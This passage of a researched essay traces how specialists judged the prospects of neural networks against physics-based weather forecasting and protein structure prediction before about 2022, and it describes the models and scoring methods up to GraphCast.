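# Expert skepticism before the deep learning breakthroughs in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction

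## Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction before deep learning

In the early 2020s, neural networks overtook the established methods in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, sooner than most specialists had expected. Weather forecasters try to predict the state of the atmosphere some days ahead, while protein scientists try to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers on large data sets), forecasters solved the equations of physics on supercomputers. Protein scientists had physical models too, but their best predictions mostly came from comparing a new protein with proteins they already knew.

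### From observations to a forecast

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) forecasts the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, starting from an estimate of the present state. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, trace the idea to Abbe and Bjerknes, who proposed around 1900 to treat forecasting as an initial value problem in physics. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the calculation by hand in 1922, with little success. A group in Princeton ran the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Bauer and colleagues estimate that forecasts have improved slowly but steadily since the 1980s, by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

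The usual standard of comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Medium-range forecasts cover about three to ten days ahead, or slightly more. In *WeatherBench*, a benchmark for learned weather models, Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) call the IFS the gold standard for this range.

*Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021) describes daily weather forecasting as a chain of steps that begins with observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, radar and satellites. Even millions of measurements a day do not determine the full state of the atmosphere. They cluster over populated land and contain errors, and most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which meteorologists have to infer temperature or humidity.

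Data assimilation fills the gaps. It combines the observations with a short forecast that started from the previous estimate, and so from all earlier observations. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, looks for the atmospheric state that best fits both. Leaving out a term for instrument bias, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, give the quantity to minimise as, in slightly simplified notation,

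$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_b)^T B^{-1}(x-x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y-H(x))^T R^{-1}(y-H(x))$$

Here $x$ is a candidate state at the start of a time window, $x_b$ is the short forecast for that moment, and $y$ holds the observations made during the window. $H(x)$ is what the instruments would have measured if $x$ were true. To calculate it, the computer must run the forecast model through the window. The matrices $B$ and $R$ describe how large the errors of the short forecast and of the observations tend to be. The first term grows as the candidate moves away from the forecast, the second grows as it moves away from the observations, and each counts for more when its source is more reliable. If the forecast for a single place is 10 degrees, the thermometer reads 12, and the thermometer's error variance is a third of the forecast's, the best estimate is 11.5. Meteorologists call the result for the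 whole globe the analysis.

The model starts from the analysis and solves equations for wind, pressure, density and temperature, which express the conservation of momentum, mass and energy on a rotating planet. Nobody can solve them exactly, so the computer approximates the solution in small time steps on a grid. Around 2020 the IFS used a spacing of about 10 km, and a ten-day forecast took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, according to Rasp and colleagues.

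Thunderstorm updraughts, turbulent eddies near the ground and the growth of cloud droplets are too small for a weather model with a 10 km grid to resolve, but they move enough heat, moisture and momentum to affect the larger flow. Modellers therefore estimate their combined effect from the grid-scale values, using partly empirical formulas called parameterizations. A convection scheme, for example, uses the temperature and humidity in a column of air to estimate the heating and rain that unresolved storms would produce there. So although the large-scale motion in a "physics-based" model follows from well-established laws, its clouds and rain depend heavily on formulas that people have tuned.

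The last step, post-processing, removes systematic errors from the raw output, such as a persistent warm bias at a valley station, and adapts the forecast to local detail. Rasp and Thuerey (2020) note in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* that this was the only step of the operational chain that used a learning algorithm at the time, usually a simple linear one.

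### Chaos and ensembles

Small errors in the analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere's current state, grow as a forecast runs. In 1963, Edward Lorenz used a model of three equations to show that a system can follow fixed laws and still become unpredictable because tiny differences in its starting state grow. Experiments with early global models in the 1960s then suggested that useful forecasts of day-to-day weather could extend only about two weeks ahead. Lorenz's purpose bears on the later debate about machine learning. According to Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, he built his model to refute the claim that forecasters could predict far ahead from data alone, once the record was long enough to contain a close match for today's weather.

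The two-week figure is an average. Write the laws of motion as $\dot{X}=F(X)$, where $X$ is the state of the atmosphere. A small error $\delta X$ then grows according to

$$\frac{d\,\delta X}{dt} = \frac{dF}{dX}\,\delta X$$

and because $F$ is nonlinear, the growth rate $dF/dX$ depends on the state itself. On some days errors stay small for a week. On others they explode within hours, and Palmer's example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England after a badly wrong forecast. A better model does not cure this, in his view, and a finer grid may even resolve the instability more sharply.

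Forecasters responded by running many forecasts instead of one. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting dates the centre's first ensemble to 1992 and describes a set of 51 forecasts, made up of one control run from the best available data and 50 runs with slight changes to the starting state and the model. If 17 of the 51 show a gale in a given town, the raw probability is one in three. Forecasters can also use the spread among the runs to judge how far to trust any single one.

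### ERA5 and the measurement of error

A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past atmospheric states to predict later ones, so it needs a long, consistent record of those states. Raw observations have gaps, and the instruments have changed over the decades. Meteorologists therefore create a record called a reanalysis by running one fixed version of a data assimilation system over the old observations. ECMWF produced the ERA5 reanalysis this way.

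Hersbach and colleagues built ERA5 on the version of the IFS that was in daily use for most of 2016. The system processes past observations in twelve-hour windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 universal time. Within each window, 4D-Var adjusts a short forecast to fit the observations, and the system stores the resulting global fields for every hour. A new short forecast, starting nine hours into the window, supplies the first guess for the next window. This produces an hourly record at 31 km spacing and 137 vertical levels, now reaching back to 1940.

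Every field in ERA5 therefore contains some output from a physics-based model, in an amount that varies by place and year. Hersbach's June 2023 guidance in the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* explains that ERA5 relies mostly on observations where they are dense and on the model where they are sparse. For the early 1940s, the only observations available to it were from the surface, mostly in the northern hemisphere, while satellites supplied large numbers of observations from the end of the 1970s. Precipitation depends on the model more than most quantities do, because ECMWF uses short forecasts to complete the hourly series, and Rasp and colleagues warn that ERA5 precipitation often deviates strongly from measured rain. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) reports that most of the learned weather models now available were trained on ERA5, so although they solve no equations of motion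 themselves, they learned from data produced partly by a model that does.

ERA5 also serves as the "truth" against which researchers score forecasts. The standard score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which WeatherBench defines as

$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{lat}N_{lon}}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}L(j)\,(f_{i,j,k}-t_{i,j,k})^2}$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $t$ the truth at latitude $j$ and longitude $k$, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. The weight $L(j)$ is proportional to the cosine of the latitude. Without it the small grid cells near the poles would count as much as the large ones at the equator. Squaring makes big misses expensive: errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 at four equally weighted points average 2, but their RMSE is about 2.6.

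Forecasts are most often scored on Z500, the geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, roughly 5.5 km up. Geopotential is height multiplied by the strength of gravity, so an error of 100 m² s⁻² means the forecast puts the pressure surface about 10 metres too high or too low. A map of Z500 shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather below. The field is smooth, and physics-based models predict it very well.

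### Sequences, structures and CASP

A protein is a chain built from twenty standard kinds of amino acid. Biologists write the chain as a sequence of letters and call each position a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but measuring its structure can take a laboratory months or years, because researchers have to crystallise the protein and scatter X-rays from it, or image many frozen copies under an electron microscope. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971 and held more than 150,000 structures by 2020.

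In principle, one could compute a protein's fold from physics by finding the shape with the lowest energy, but this proved very hard in practice. An easier method uses the archive of solved structures. Evolution tends to preserve a protein's shape longer than its exact sequence, so a new protein whose sequence resembles that of a solved one probably folds in a similar way. The modeller can then use the solved structure as a template and adjust it to the new sequence.

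Where no template exists, related sequences can still help. Researchers collect versions of the same protein from many species and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Suppose that residues 30 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation at 30 may spoil the fit, and a second mutation at 75 may restore it, so the two positions tend to change together. Columns that vary together therefore suggest that two residues are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) describes how academic groups used this idea to predict protein structures during the 2010s. They predicted which pairs of residues were in contact, typically within 8 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), then used a program to search for a shape that fit those contacts. The method needs many related sequences, and for some proteins biologists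 knew only a few.

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has run blind tests of protein structure prediction methods every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimentalists have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, and release only the sequences. Research groups submit their predicted structures before a deadline, and assessors compare these with the measured ones. Since the entrants have not seen the answers, they cannot tune their methods to them. CASP treats proteins with a usable template separately from those without one, and the second category, called free modelling, is harder.

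CASP's main accuracy score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the residues that end up close to their true positions, taking the central carbon atom of each residue as its location. It does this for four distances and averages the percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of residues within $d$ ångström. If 40 percent of the residues lie within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and 95 percent within 8, the score is 275 divided by 4, or 68.75. Neighbouring residues along the chain sit about 3.8 ångström apart, so the 8-ångström test is lenient and mainly checks that the overall fold is right. A stricter variant, GDT_HA, halves each distance. If only 15 percent of the residues in this example were within half an ångström, the same prediction would get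 48.75.

### What counts as beating the existing method

In weather forecasting, a claim that a learned model beats the physics-based one means little unless the quantity, lead time and baseline are specified. Predicting Z500 five days ahead is a different task from predicting rainfall one day ahead or the strength of a hurricane. The easiest baselines to beat are persistence, which repeats today's weather, and climatology, which gives the average for the time of year. WeatherBench also includes the IFS at two very coarse resolutions, because these versions need an amount of computing closer to that of a small neural network. Rasp and Thuerey caution that nobody had tuned the IFS for such coarse grids, so beating those versions is little evidence that a model can beat the operational IFS, which ECMWF has tuned over many years.

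RMSE puts a single sharp forecast at a disadvantage against a blurred one, whatever produced them. Suppose a quantity at one place is equally likely to turn out to be 0 or 10. A forecaster who always predicts 10 is exactly right half the time but has an RMSE of about 7.1, while one who always predicts 5 is never right but has an RMSE of 5. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict this kind of average, and its maps grow smoother as the lead time increases. Rasp and Thuerey found no extreme rainfall in their own network's five-day forecasts. Averaging an ensemble of physics-based forecasts lowers the RMSE in the same way and, as Palmer points out, filters out the extreme events that users most need to hear about.

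In WeatherBench, the networks start from ERA5, while the operational IFS starts from its own, slightly different analysis. The IFS therefore already has some error at hour zero when ERA5 is treated as the truth. Rasp and Thuerey expect this to matter mainly in the first two days. ERA5 also has the advantage of twelve-hour windows, so its analysis for noon uses observations made as late as 21:00, which a forecaster working in real time at noon does not have.

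A larger ambiguity is how much of the forecasting chain the network replaces. A network that starts from an analysis replaces the model run but not data assimilation, which itself uses a physics-based model. Schultz and colleagues asked about a more ambitious single network that would turn raw observations into finished forecasts. Doubts about that network could be right even if a network that replaces only the model run works well.

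Protein structure prediction has no lead time, and the closest equivalent is how much the target differs from the structures in the Protein Data Bank. A group can rank first on proteins with good templates and still do poorly in free modelling. Starting data matter here too, since a method that uses a multiple sequence alignment has much more information than one that uses a single sequence. Comparisons between years are less reliable than comparisons within one round of CASP, because the difficulty of the targets varies.

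Protein structure prediction also differs in what a new method has to beat. By 2018 the leading academic methods already used neural networks to read alignments, so outscoring them did not show that learning worked better than physics-based modeling. A more demanding test is whether a predicted structure is accurate enough to replace an experimentally measured one. A high GDT_TS does not settle that. AlQuraishi points out that biologists often care about a few atoms in an active site, the pocket where a protein's chemical reactions take place, and a score averaged over the whole chain can hide an error there.

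## What weather scientists predicted for machine learning, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and early 2021, a handful of scientists wrote down what they expected neural networks to achieve in weather forecasting. Most doubted, some more strongly than others, that a network would match the physics-based models in the medium range. Some predictions covered only the forecast model, while others covered the whole chain from observations to finished forecasts.

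### First experiments, 2018 and 2019

In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, ECMWF scientists Dueben and Bauer (2018) asked whether a model trained on past weather could compete with one built on the equations of motion. They called the question controversial and studied it with deliberately small networks.

They began with Lorenz'95, a simple chaotic system that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. Their version had 8 large-scale variables, 64 medium-scale ones and 512 small-scale ones, but they gave the networks only the 8 large-scale ones. For comparison, they also ran the true equations with the smaller scales left out. A network that updated each variable from its near neighbours was less accurate than these equations early in the forecast but more accurate towards the end.

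For the real atmosphere, the network learned from 67,200 hourly maps of Z500 from ERA5, covering 2010 to 2017 on a grid of 60 by 31 points. It learned how the map changes over one hour and was applied repeatedly to reach longer lead times. The best version beat persistence throughout a five-day forecast and, in the early part, also beat the IFS run at a very coarse resolution. Adding near-surface temperature as a second field did not improve the Z500 forecasts, and no version stayed stable for more than two weeks.

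Dueben and Bauer concluded that it "remains an open question" whether a network would ever be competitive with the best forecast models. They were more pessimistic about networks like their own, which step a gridded atmosphere forward in time. They thought it would be "difficult" for these to compete in the medium and long range, so they recommended starting with short-term and perhaps regional forecasts. They did not predict when networks might become competitive. They also wrote that global models that solve the physical equations "may become obsolete", since a network might use more of the available observations and run at a higher resolution with less computing.

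The experiment showed that the approach worked at all, but not how well it could eventually perform. The toy model described the atmosphere with 1,860 numbers, while a leading forecast model used up to a billion. Dueben and Bauer acknowledged that a fair comparison would need training on the scale of a large supercomputing project.

A workshop on machine learning for weather and climate was held in Oxford in September 2019. According to *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate*, written mostly by members of the workshop's post-processing group, speakers in some of the first lectures divided the field into three kinds of work: correcting the output of physics-based models, imitating individual processes within those models, and building full models with machine learning. Replacing physics-based models entirely was therefore already a recognised,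 though disputed, line of research.

Schultz and colleagues report that the main complaints at the workshop were that nobody could explain how a deep network reached its results and that nothing ensured that those results obeyed physical laws. They thought part of the scepticism was poorly founded, because some researchers had tried rather simple networks that were clearly unsuited to the task and then used the results to dismiss much more powerful ones.

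They also found fault with some of the optimistic results, so a careful reader in 2019 had reason to distrust some of the successes as well as the failures. In several environmental studies, researchers had randomly divided a continuous record into training and test data. Because weather at noon closely resembles weather at one o'clock, the network had in effect already seen much of the test data, and the researchers reported more skill than it had.

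### The predictions of 2020

The best support for optimism came from better networks. Weyn, Durran and Caruana published one in 2019 and another in 2020. Rasp and Thuerey describe the second, which predicted Z500 and the temperature about 1.5 km up in six-hour steps. It used a map of the globe projected onto the faces of a cube, because a latitude-longitude grid distorts the regions near the poles. It was also trained over two consecutive steps to keep it stable when it ran on its own output. Such a model can run for any length of time, whereas Rasp and Thuerey trained their own networks to predict the weather directly at a chosen lead time of up to five days.

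Rasp and Thuerey compared both networks with the IFS. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, with Z500 in m² s⁻² and the temperature two metres above the ground in kelvin. Their own entry is for the version that used one network for all lead times.

| Forecast | Z500, 3 days | Z500, 5 days | Temperature, 3 days | Temperature, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS on a grid of about 310 km | 489 | 743 | 3.21 | 3.69 |
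| Weyn, Durran and Caruana | 373 | 611 | not scored | not scored |
| Rasp and Thuerey | 284 | 499 | 1.48 | 1.92 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 | 1.35 | 1.77 |

In 2018, a neural network beat a very coarse version of the IFS for the early part of a five-day forecast. By 2020, Weyn, Durran and Caruana had beaten a less coarse version at both three and five days, and Rasp and Thuerey had improved on their results. This progress gave grounds for optimism, even though nobody had tuned the IFS for such coarse grids.

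At five days, the error of Rasp and Thuerey's model was still about 50 percent larger than that of the operational IFS for Z500, but only 8 percent larger for temperature near the ground. They warned against reading much into the temperature figure, because they had scored everything on a very coarse grid and had not post-processed the IFS output. Both choices matter a great deal for surface temperature.

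The firmest prediction of the period came from Tim Palmer, a physicist who had helped to develop ECMWF's ensemble forecasts. In *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030*, Palmer (2020) called it "extremely unlikely" that AI would fully replace NWP in the medium range, and he did not believe that it would "ever compete seriously" at days 7 to 10. The second claim is bolder, because a weather centre might have many reasons to keep its physics-based model even after a learned model had become just as accurate.

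The essay, which Palmer wrote for a World Meteorological Organization white paper, is dated 11 June 2020, and he posted it on 3 July 2020. The quoted phrases come from a revised version he posted on 19 April 2022, so they are evidence of what he was willing to publish then, but not of his exact wording in 2020. His main argument does date from 2020, since Rasp and Thuerey cited the essay that year for a theoretical reason to expect too little training data.

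Palmer also wanted weather services to pool their money and staff in roughly one global model system per continent, with a grid of 1 to 3 km, running on the largest class of supercomputers. National services would give up their own regional models and turn the global forecasts into products for local users. AI would have a supporting role, adding local detail to the global forecasts, correcting their errors and predicting the next few hours from the latest observations. He hoped it would help with seasonal forecasting as well. The case for this plan depended a good deal on his prediction, since the plan would have looked less attractive to anyone who expected a neural network to take over medium-range forecasting before 2030.

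Rasp and Thuerey were more guarded. In a summary for general readers, they wrote that a large gap remained between learned models and the best high-resolution ones, and that a purely data-driven approach was "unlikely" to close it because there was not enough training data. The prediction in their conclusion was narrower. They assumed that learned models would improve greatly if trained on all the climate simulations available at about the resolution of ERA5, and they thought data would be too scarce only for challenging operational models, which have 10 km grids. They set no time limit in either the summary or the conclusion.

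Dueben, by then ECMWF's coordinator for machine learning, gave his view in two talks. In the earlier one, *Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF* (Dueben, 2020), he showed the audience how Z500 evolved in the historical record and in the 2018 network's forecast, and challenged them to tell which was which. He then asked whether such networks could replace the entire forecast system and answered "Unlikely". He said the simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to make the networks more complex, and only about 40 years of data existed. He added that it was hard for learned models to compete "Because our models are astonishing!"

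Dueben returned to the subject in *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*, a talk at a workshop that ECMWF held with the European Space Agency from 5 to 8 October 2020. He asked whether neural networks were the future of medium-range prediction, and his answer was again "Unlikely". His reasons had changed slightly. He no longer called the simulations unstable, but said instead that they drifted in long runs and that it was unclear how to make them respect conservation laws. He also said there was "a lot of progress at the moment".

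In both talks he showed a scale of where the field might be ten years later, from machine learning having no long-term effect to it having replaced conventional models. He didn't mark a best guess on the scale and commented that "the uncertainty range is still very large". So he thought replacement was improbable but could imagine it happening by 2030. His position was much weaker than Palmer's, which is unclear if one quotes only the word "unlikely".

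Dueben also argued against both skeptics and enthusiasts. At the October workshop, he sketched a conservative weather scientist who thinks machine learning is a passing wave, and urged him to treat it as "an amazing expansion to your toolbox". He also sketched a supercomputing specialist who believes machine learning will sooner or later replace every conventional tool, and asked him to consider the decades of work in the existing models and the complexity of the problem.

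### ECMWF's roadmap

In January 2021, ECMWF published *Machine learning at ECMWF*, a ten-year roadmap with Dueben as first author and Bauer among his ten co-authors. It contains 13 dated milestones up to 2025, most of them about hardware, software, training courses and data sets. Two directly concern forecasting. ECMWF planned to have at least five machine learning applications in daily operations by the second half of 2023. It also wanted at least two cases by 2025 in which machine learning accelerators made parts of the conventional model run more efficiently.

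The authors set no scientific milestones, on the grounds that it "would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". They did list the applications that seemed most promising for daily use within three years:

- processing observations, and calculating what an instrument would measure for a given state of the atmosphere
- correcting systematic errors during data assimilation
- imitating parameterizations
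- post-processing ensemble forecasts
- scheduling jobs and detecting faults on the supercomputer

This list does not include the forecast model itself. Forecasting with neural networks appears only in an appendix, as one of 25 projects, and its planned next step was to explore a different type of grid with a Swiss university.

The authors expected machine learning to be fully integrated into NWP by 2031 and to have improved predictions in many parts of the workflow. They thought its tools would be so ordinary that nobody could pick them out any more. They did not predict that a neural network would produce the main forecast.

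Dueben introduced the roadmap in *The next 10 years of machine learning at ECMWF*, at a seminar on 26 January (ECMWF, 2021). His example was a network that imitates one parameterization, the drag that small atmospheric waves exert on the wind. It took about as much computing time as the original formula on ordinary processors, and was ten times faster on graphics processors when tested outside the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based forecasting model. He wanted scientists in 2023 to be able to retrieve training data easily, train the network on a shared cloud and call it from within the IFS, which would still make the forecast.

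The roadmap is imperfect evidence of what ECMWF expected, because an organisation may leave something out of a plan when the research is too young to schedule. ECMWF did keep other possibilities open. It aimed to find out where machine learning "fits into, benefits or replaces" existing work, and it was already testing networks that take in the full three-dimensional state of the atmosphere. It also expected to find areas where machine learning would not beat existing methods. Still, if ECMWF had thought a learned model might overtake the IFS within three years, it would hardly have left the subject to a single line in an appendix. The roadmap may be better evidence of expectations than any of the essays and talks, because it guided the use of staff and computers.

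### Replacing the model and replacing the chain

These authors all discussed "replacing" conventional forecasting, but a network can replace more or less of it. The least ambitious network replaces one formula inside the model, as in Dueben's drag example. A more ambitious one replaces the whole model run but still starts from the analysis. The most ambitious system would also take over data assimilation and post-processing.

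Nearly all experiments in medium-range forecasting up to 2020 belonged to the middle case. Dueben and Bauer pointed out that a network trained on reanalysis data can replace only the forecast step, and that a conventional assimilation system still has to supply its starting point. Rasp and Thuerey made the same observation about any future network that matched the physical models. A scientist could therefore believe, without contradiction, that a network could compete in the medium range and that conventional models would still be needed.

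Schultz and colleagues (2021) deliberately asked about the most ambitious case, whether deep learning could replace most or all of the existing forecasting systems, and concluded that the question "cannot be answered at this point". They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but said that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" would have to come first, and gave no date.

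Many of their reasons involve raw observations. Instruments fail, drift and leave gaps, and existing assimilation systems contain a lot of code to handle this. Weather also involves processes on many scales, and the extreme events that matter most to the public are rare in the record. Users also need uncertainty estimates, and learned methods were far from matching the ensembles at providing them. Researchers in other branches of deep learning had partial solutions to many of these problems, but no single method could handle them all. Earlier attempts at a complete system had forecast only about a day ahead or had used a small part of the available data.

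Schultz and colleagues argued that deep learning is better suited to the whole task of turning observations into a defined set of products than to replacing the numerical model, with its grid and operators. They envisioned several networks, each trained for a few products, and thought the resulting forecasts might equal or surpass existing ones for particular users. They thought success would probably require some built-in knowledge of physics but left open how much. Networks first succeeded at replacing the model run, the task that Schultz and colleagues had considered less suitable.

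Only a system that works directly from observations would test what Schultz and colleagues wrote about "fundamental breakthroughs". It would be misleading to count their statement, along with Palmer's "extremely unlikely", as a failed forecast about learned weather models.

### Comparing the predictions

These scientists expected machine learning to help almost everywhere else in the forecasting chain, and several expected full learned models to do well at very short and very long lead times. Dueben showed Google's one-hour rain forecasts and a network that predicted El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, more than a year ahead. Palmer was also hopeful about forecasts for the next few hours and for whole seasons. Physics-based models were strongest in the medium range, between these extremes. Rasp and Thuerey gave this as a reason for their doubts, arguing that physical modelling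 had already achieved so much there that it would be hard to do better with the available observations.

Most of the doubters had experience with the new methods. Dueben, Bauer, Rasp and Thuerey had all built neural networks for weather forecasting, and their own experiments shaped their predictions.

However, they were a small, connected group. Dueben wrote or co-wrote five of the documents discussed here, counting the slides of his talks. He, Rasp, Thuerey and Weyn had created the WeatherBench benchmark together, and Rasp and Thuerey relied on Palmer's essay for part of their argument. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of opinion in the field than if they had reached their views separately. The only evidence about weather scientists in general is impressions, such as Schultz and colleagues' account of the Oxford workshop and ECMWF's remark that some specialists saw machine learning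 as a threat.

The scientists expressed their confidence in words rather than numbers, which makes it hard to say how wrong any of them were. "Unlikely" could mean a chance of 5 percent or 35 percent. ECMWF planned as far as 2031 and Dueben's scale covered the next ten years, but the other predictions had no time limit.

| Author and date | Claim | Scope | Horizon | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
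| Dueben and Bauer, October 2018 | Learned models will struggle to compete, though physics-based models may become obsolete | Networks that step a gridded atmosphere forward, in the medium and long range | None given | "Difficult"; an "open question" overall |
| Palmer, June 2020, in the wording of April 2022 | AI will not fully replace NWP or compete seriously with it | Replacement: medium range; competition: days 7 to 10 | "Ever", in an essay about 2030 | "Extremely unlikely" for replacement |
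| Rasp and Thuerey, 2020 | Purely data-driven models will not close the gap | Operational models with 10 km grids | None given | "Unlikely" |
| Dueben, 2020, before October | Networks will not replace the conventional system | The entire forecast system | Separate scale for ten years ahead | "Unlikely", with a very large range of uncertainty |
| Dueben, October 2020 | Networks are not the future of this kind of forecast | Medium range | Separate scale for ten years ahead | "Unlikely", with a very large range of uncertainty |
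| ECMWF, January 2021 | Machine learning will be part of NWP and improve it | All parts of the workflow, with no plan to replace the forecast model | Milestones to 2025, vision for 2031 | No scientific milestones |
| Schultz and colleagues, February 2021 | Replacement needs "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" | The whole chain from observations to products | "One day" | "Not inconceivable"; no answer yet possible |

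## How learned models overtook physics-based weather forecasts

In 2020, the best learned model's five-day Z500 forecasts still had errors about 50 percent larger than those of the operational IFS. In December 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind posted a preprint on GraphCast, a learned model that predicted Z500 more accurately than ECMWF's best single forecast at every lead time up to ten days. By the 2025 hurricane season, forecasters in Miami were using learned models in their daily work. One of those models predicted storm paths more accurately than every individual physics-based model in the official comparison.

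### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken six hours apart, and predicts the next one six hours later. Each snapshot covers the planet with a 0.25-degree grid of 1,038,240 points, spaced about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has values for five surface quantities, such as the temperature two metres up, and for six atmospheric quantities, such as wind and humidity, at 37 pressure levels. This comes to 227 numbers per point and about 236 million per snapshot. Dueben and Bauer's 2018 network had described the atmosphere with 1,860 numbers.

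The network also receives inputs that don't need forecasting, such as the time of day and year, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the height of the land and the position of the coasts. The team tried using one snapshot as input, which worked less well, and three, which helped too little to justify the extra memory.

The network predicts only the change over the next six hours:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + f(X^t, X^{t-1})$$

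Here $X^t$ is the present state, $X^{t-1}$ is the state six hours earlier and $f$ is the network. If a grid point is now at 12 degrees and the network's output there is −1.5, the forecast is 10.5.

The network first transfers the data from the latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 points spread almost evenly over the globe. The team built the mesh by starting with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times over. Linked points on the mesh then exchange information 16 times, and training determines what they pass on and how each point uses what it receives. The shortest links span roughly 110 km, so information could travel less than 2,000 km in one six-hour step if the mesh had only those. The team therefore also kept the links from all the earlier, coarser meshes, the longest of which span about 7,000 km. Finally, the network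 transfers the result back to the original grid.

GraphCast forecasts further ahead by using its own output as input. The second step uses the latest real state and the first predicted one, and every later step uses only predictions. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and runs in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted squared error, which for one starting date is

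$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j}s_j\,w_j\,a_i\,\big(\hat{x}^{\tau}_{i,j}-x^{\tau}_{i,j}\big)^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the forecast and $x$ the ERA5 value for quantity $j$ at grid point $i$ after $\tau$ steps, $G$ is the set of grid points and $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell. The factor $s_j$ puts different quantities on a common scale by dividing by the variance of their six-hour changes. If one quantity typically changes by 2 units and another by 100, an error of 1 in the first costs as much as an error of 50 in the second. For the atmospheric quantities, $w_j$ is proportional to pressure, so errors in the thin air high up cost very little. All the levels at 50 hPa and higher in the atmosphere together carry only 0.66 percent of the total weight.

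A network trained only on single steps from real states may do badly over forty steps, because after the first step its input is its own slightly wrong output. Lam and colleagues therefore trained GraphCast in two main stages. The number of steps in each training forecast, $T$, was 1 for the first 300,000 adjustments and rose from 2 to 12 over the last 11,000, so the network was trained on forecasts of up to three days made from its own output. Training traced the errors back through the whole sequence, which penalised early mistakes that grew into large ones later. This improved the longer forecasts but also made their maps smoother.

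### The models of 2022

Ten months before GraphCast, Keisler (2022) presented a similar but much coarser model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*. It used a one-degree grid with six quantities at 13 levels, or about five million numbers per state. He estimated that this was 50 to 2,000 times as many as in the networks of Weyn, Durran and Caruana and of Rasp and Thuerey. He trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020, excluding three years for tuning and three more (2012, 2016 and 2020) for testing. Its forecasts for 2016 had smaller errors than those of both earlier networks. He thought the denser description of the atmosphere was probably part of the reason, but he had not tested its effect separately.

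Keisler compared his network's forecasts for 2020 with those of two operational physics-based models. They were generally better than those of the Global Forecast System (GFS), which the US weather service runs, and worse than those of ECMWF's model. The comparison excluded the tropics and fine detail. His starting states came from ERA5 and could contain information from up to 12 hours in the future, so he shifted his scores by six hours to roughly offset the advantage.

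Keisler's result counts against a general claim that learned models could not approach operational ones. It provides no evidence about days 7 to 10, the range Palmer had singled out, because hexagonal patterns began to spoil the forecasts after about six days.

He also trained a version on 712 GFS forecasts from 2021 and connected it to the live system. In one example from January 2022, it predicted how the next GFS forecast would differ from the previous one, 22 minutes before the official output appeared. So this kind of network could work from an operational model's output as well as from a reanalysis.

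FourCastNet appeared in the same month as Keisler's preprint, and Pangu-Weather followed in November 2022. Both used a 0.25-degree grid. Lam and colleagues write that all three models began to approach the accuracy of the IFS for a few quantities, up to seven days ahead. They considered Pangu-Weather the strongest competitor to GraphCast and compared the two on 252 combinations of quantity and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 99.2 percent of them. The exceptions were Z500 at 6 and 12 hours, where its error was 1.7 percent larger.

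This account of Pangu-Weather comes from a competitor, and the head-to-head test did not include the physics-based models. If Pangu-Weather counts as the first learned model to overtake ECMWF, that happened a month before GraphCast.

### GraphCast's 1,380 tests

The main benchmark was HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF produces with the IFS on a grid of about 0.1 degrees. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018. They fixed the design before anyone looked at the test data, which avoided the leakage between training and test data that Schultz and colleagues had criticised in earlier studies.

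Lam and colleagues also dealt with the unequal starting data of GraphCast and HRES. They scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational starting states, so both began with zero error. ERA5's midnight and noon states use nine hours of later observations, whereas HRES's starting states use only three. The team therefore started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00 universal time, when ERA5 also uses only three hours of later observations.

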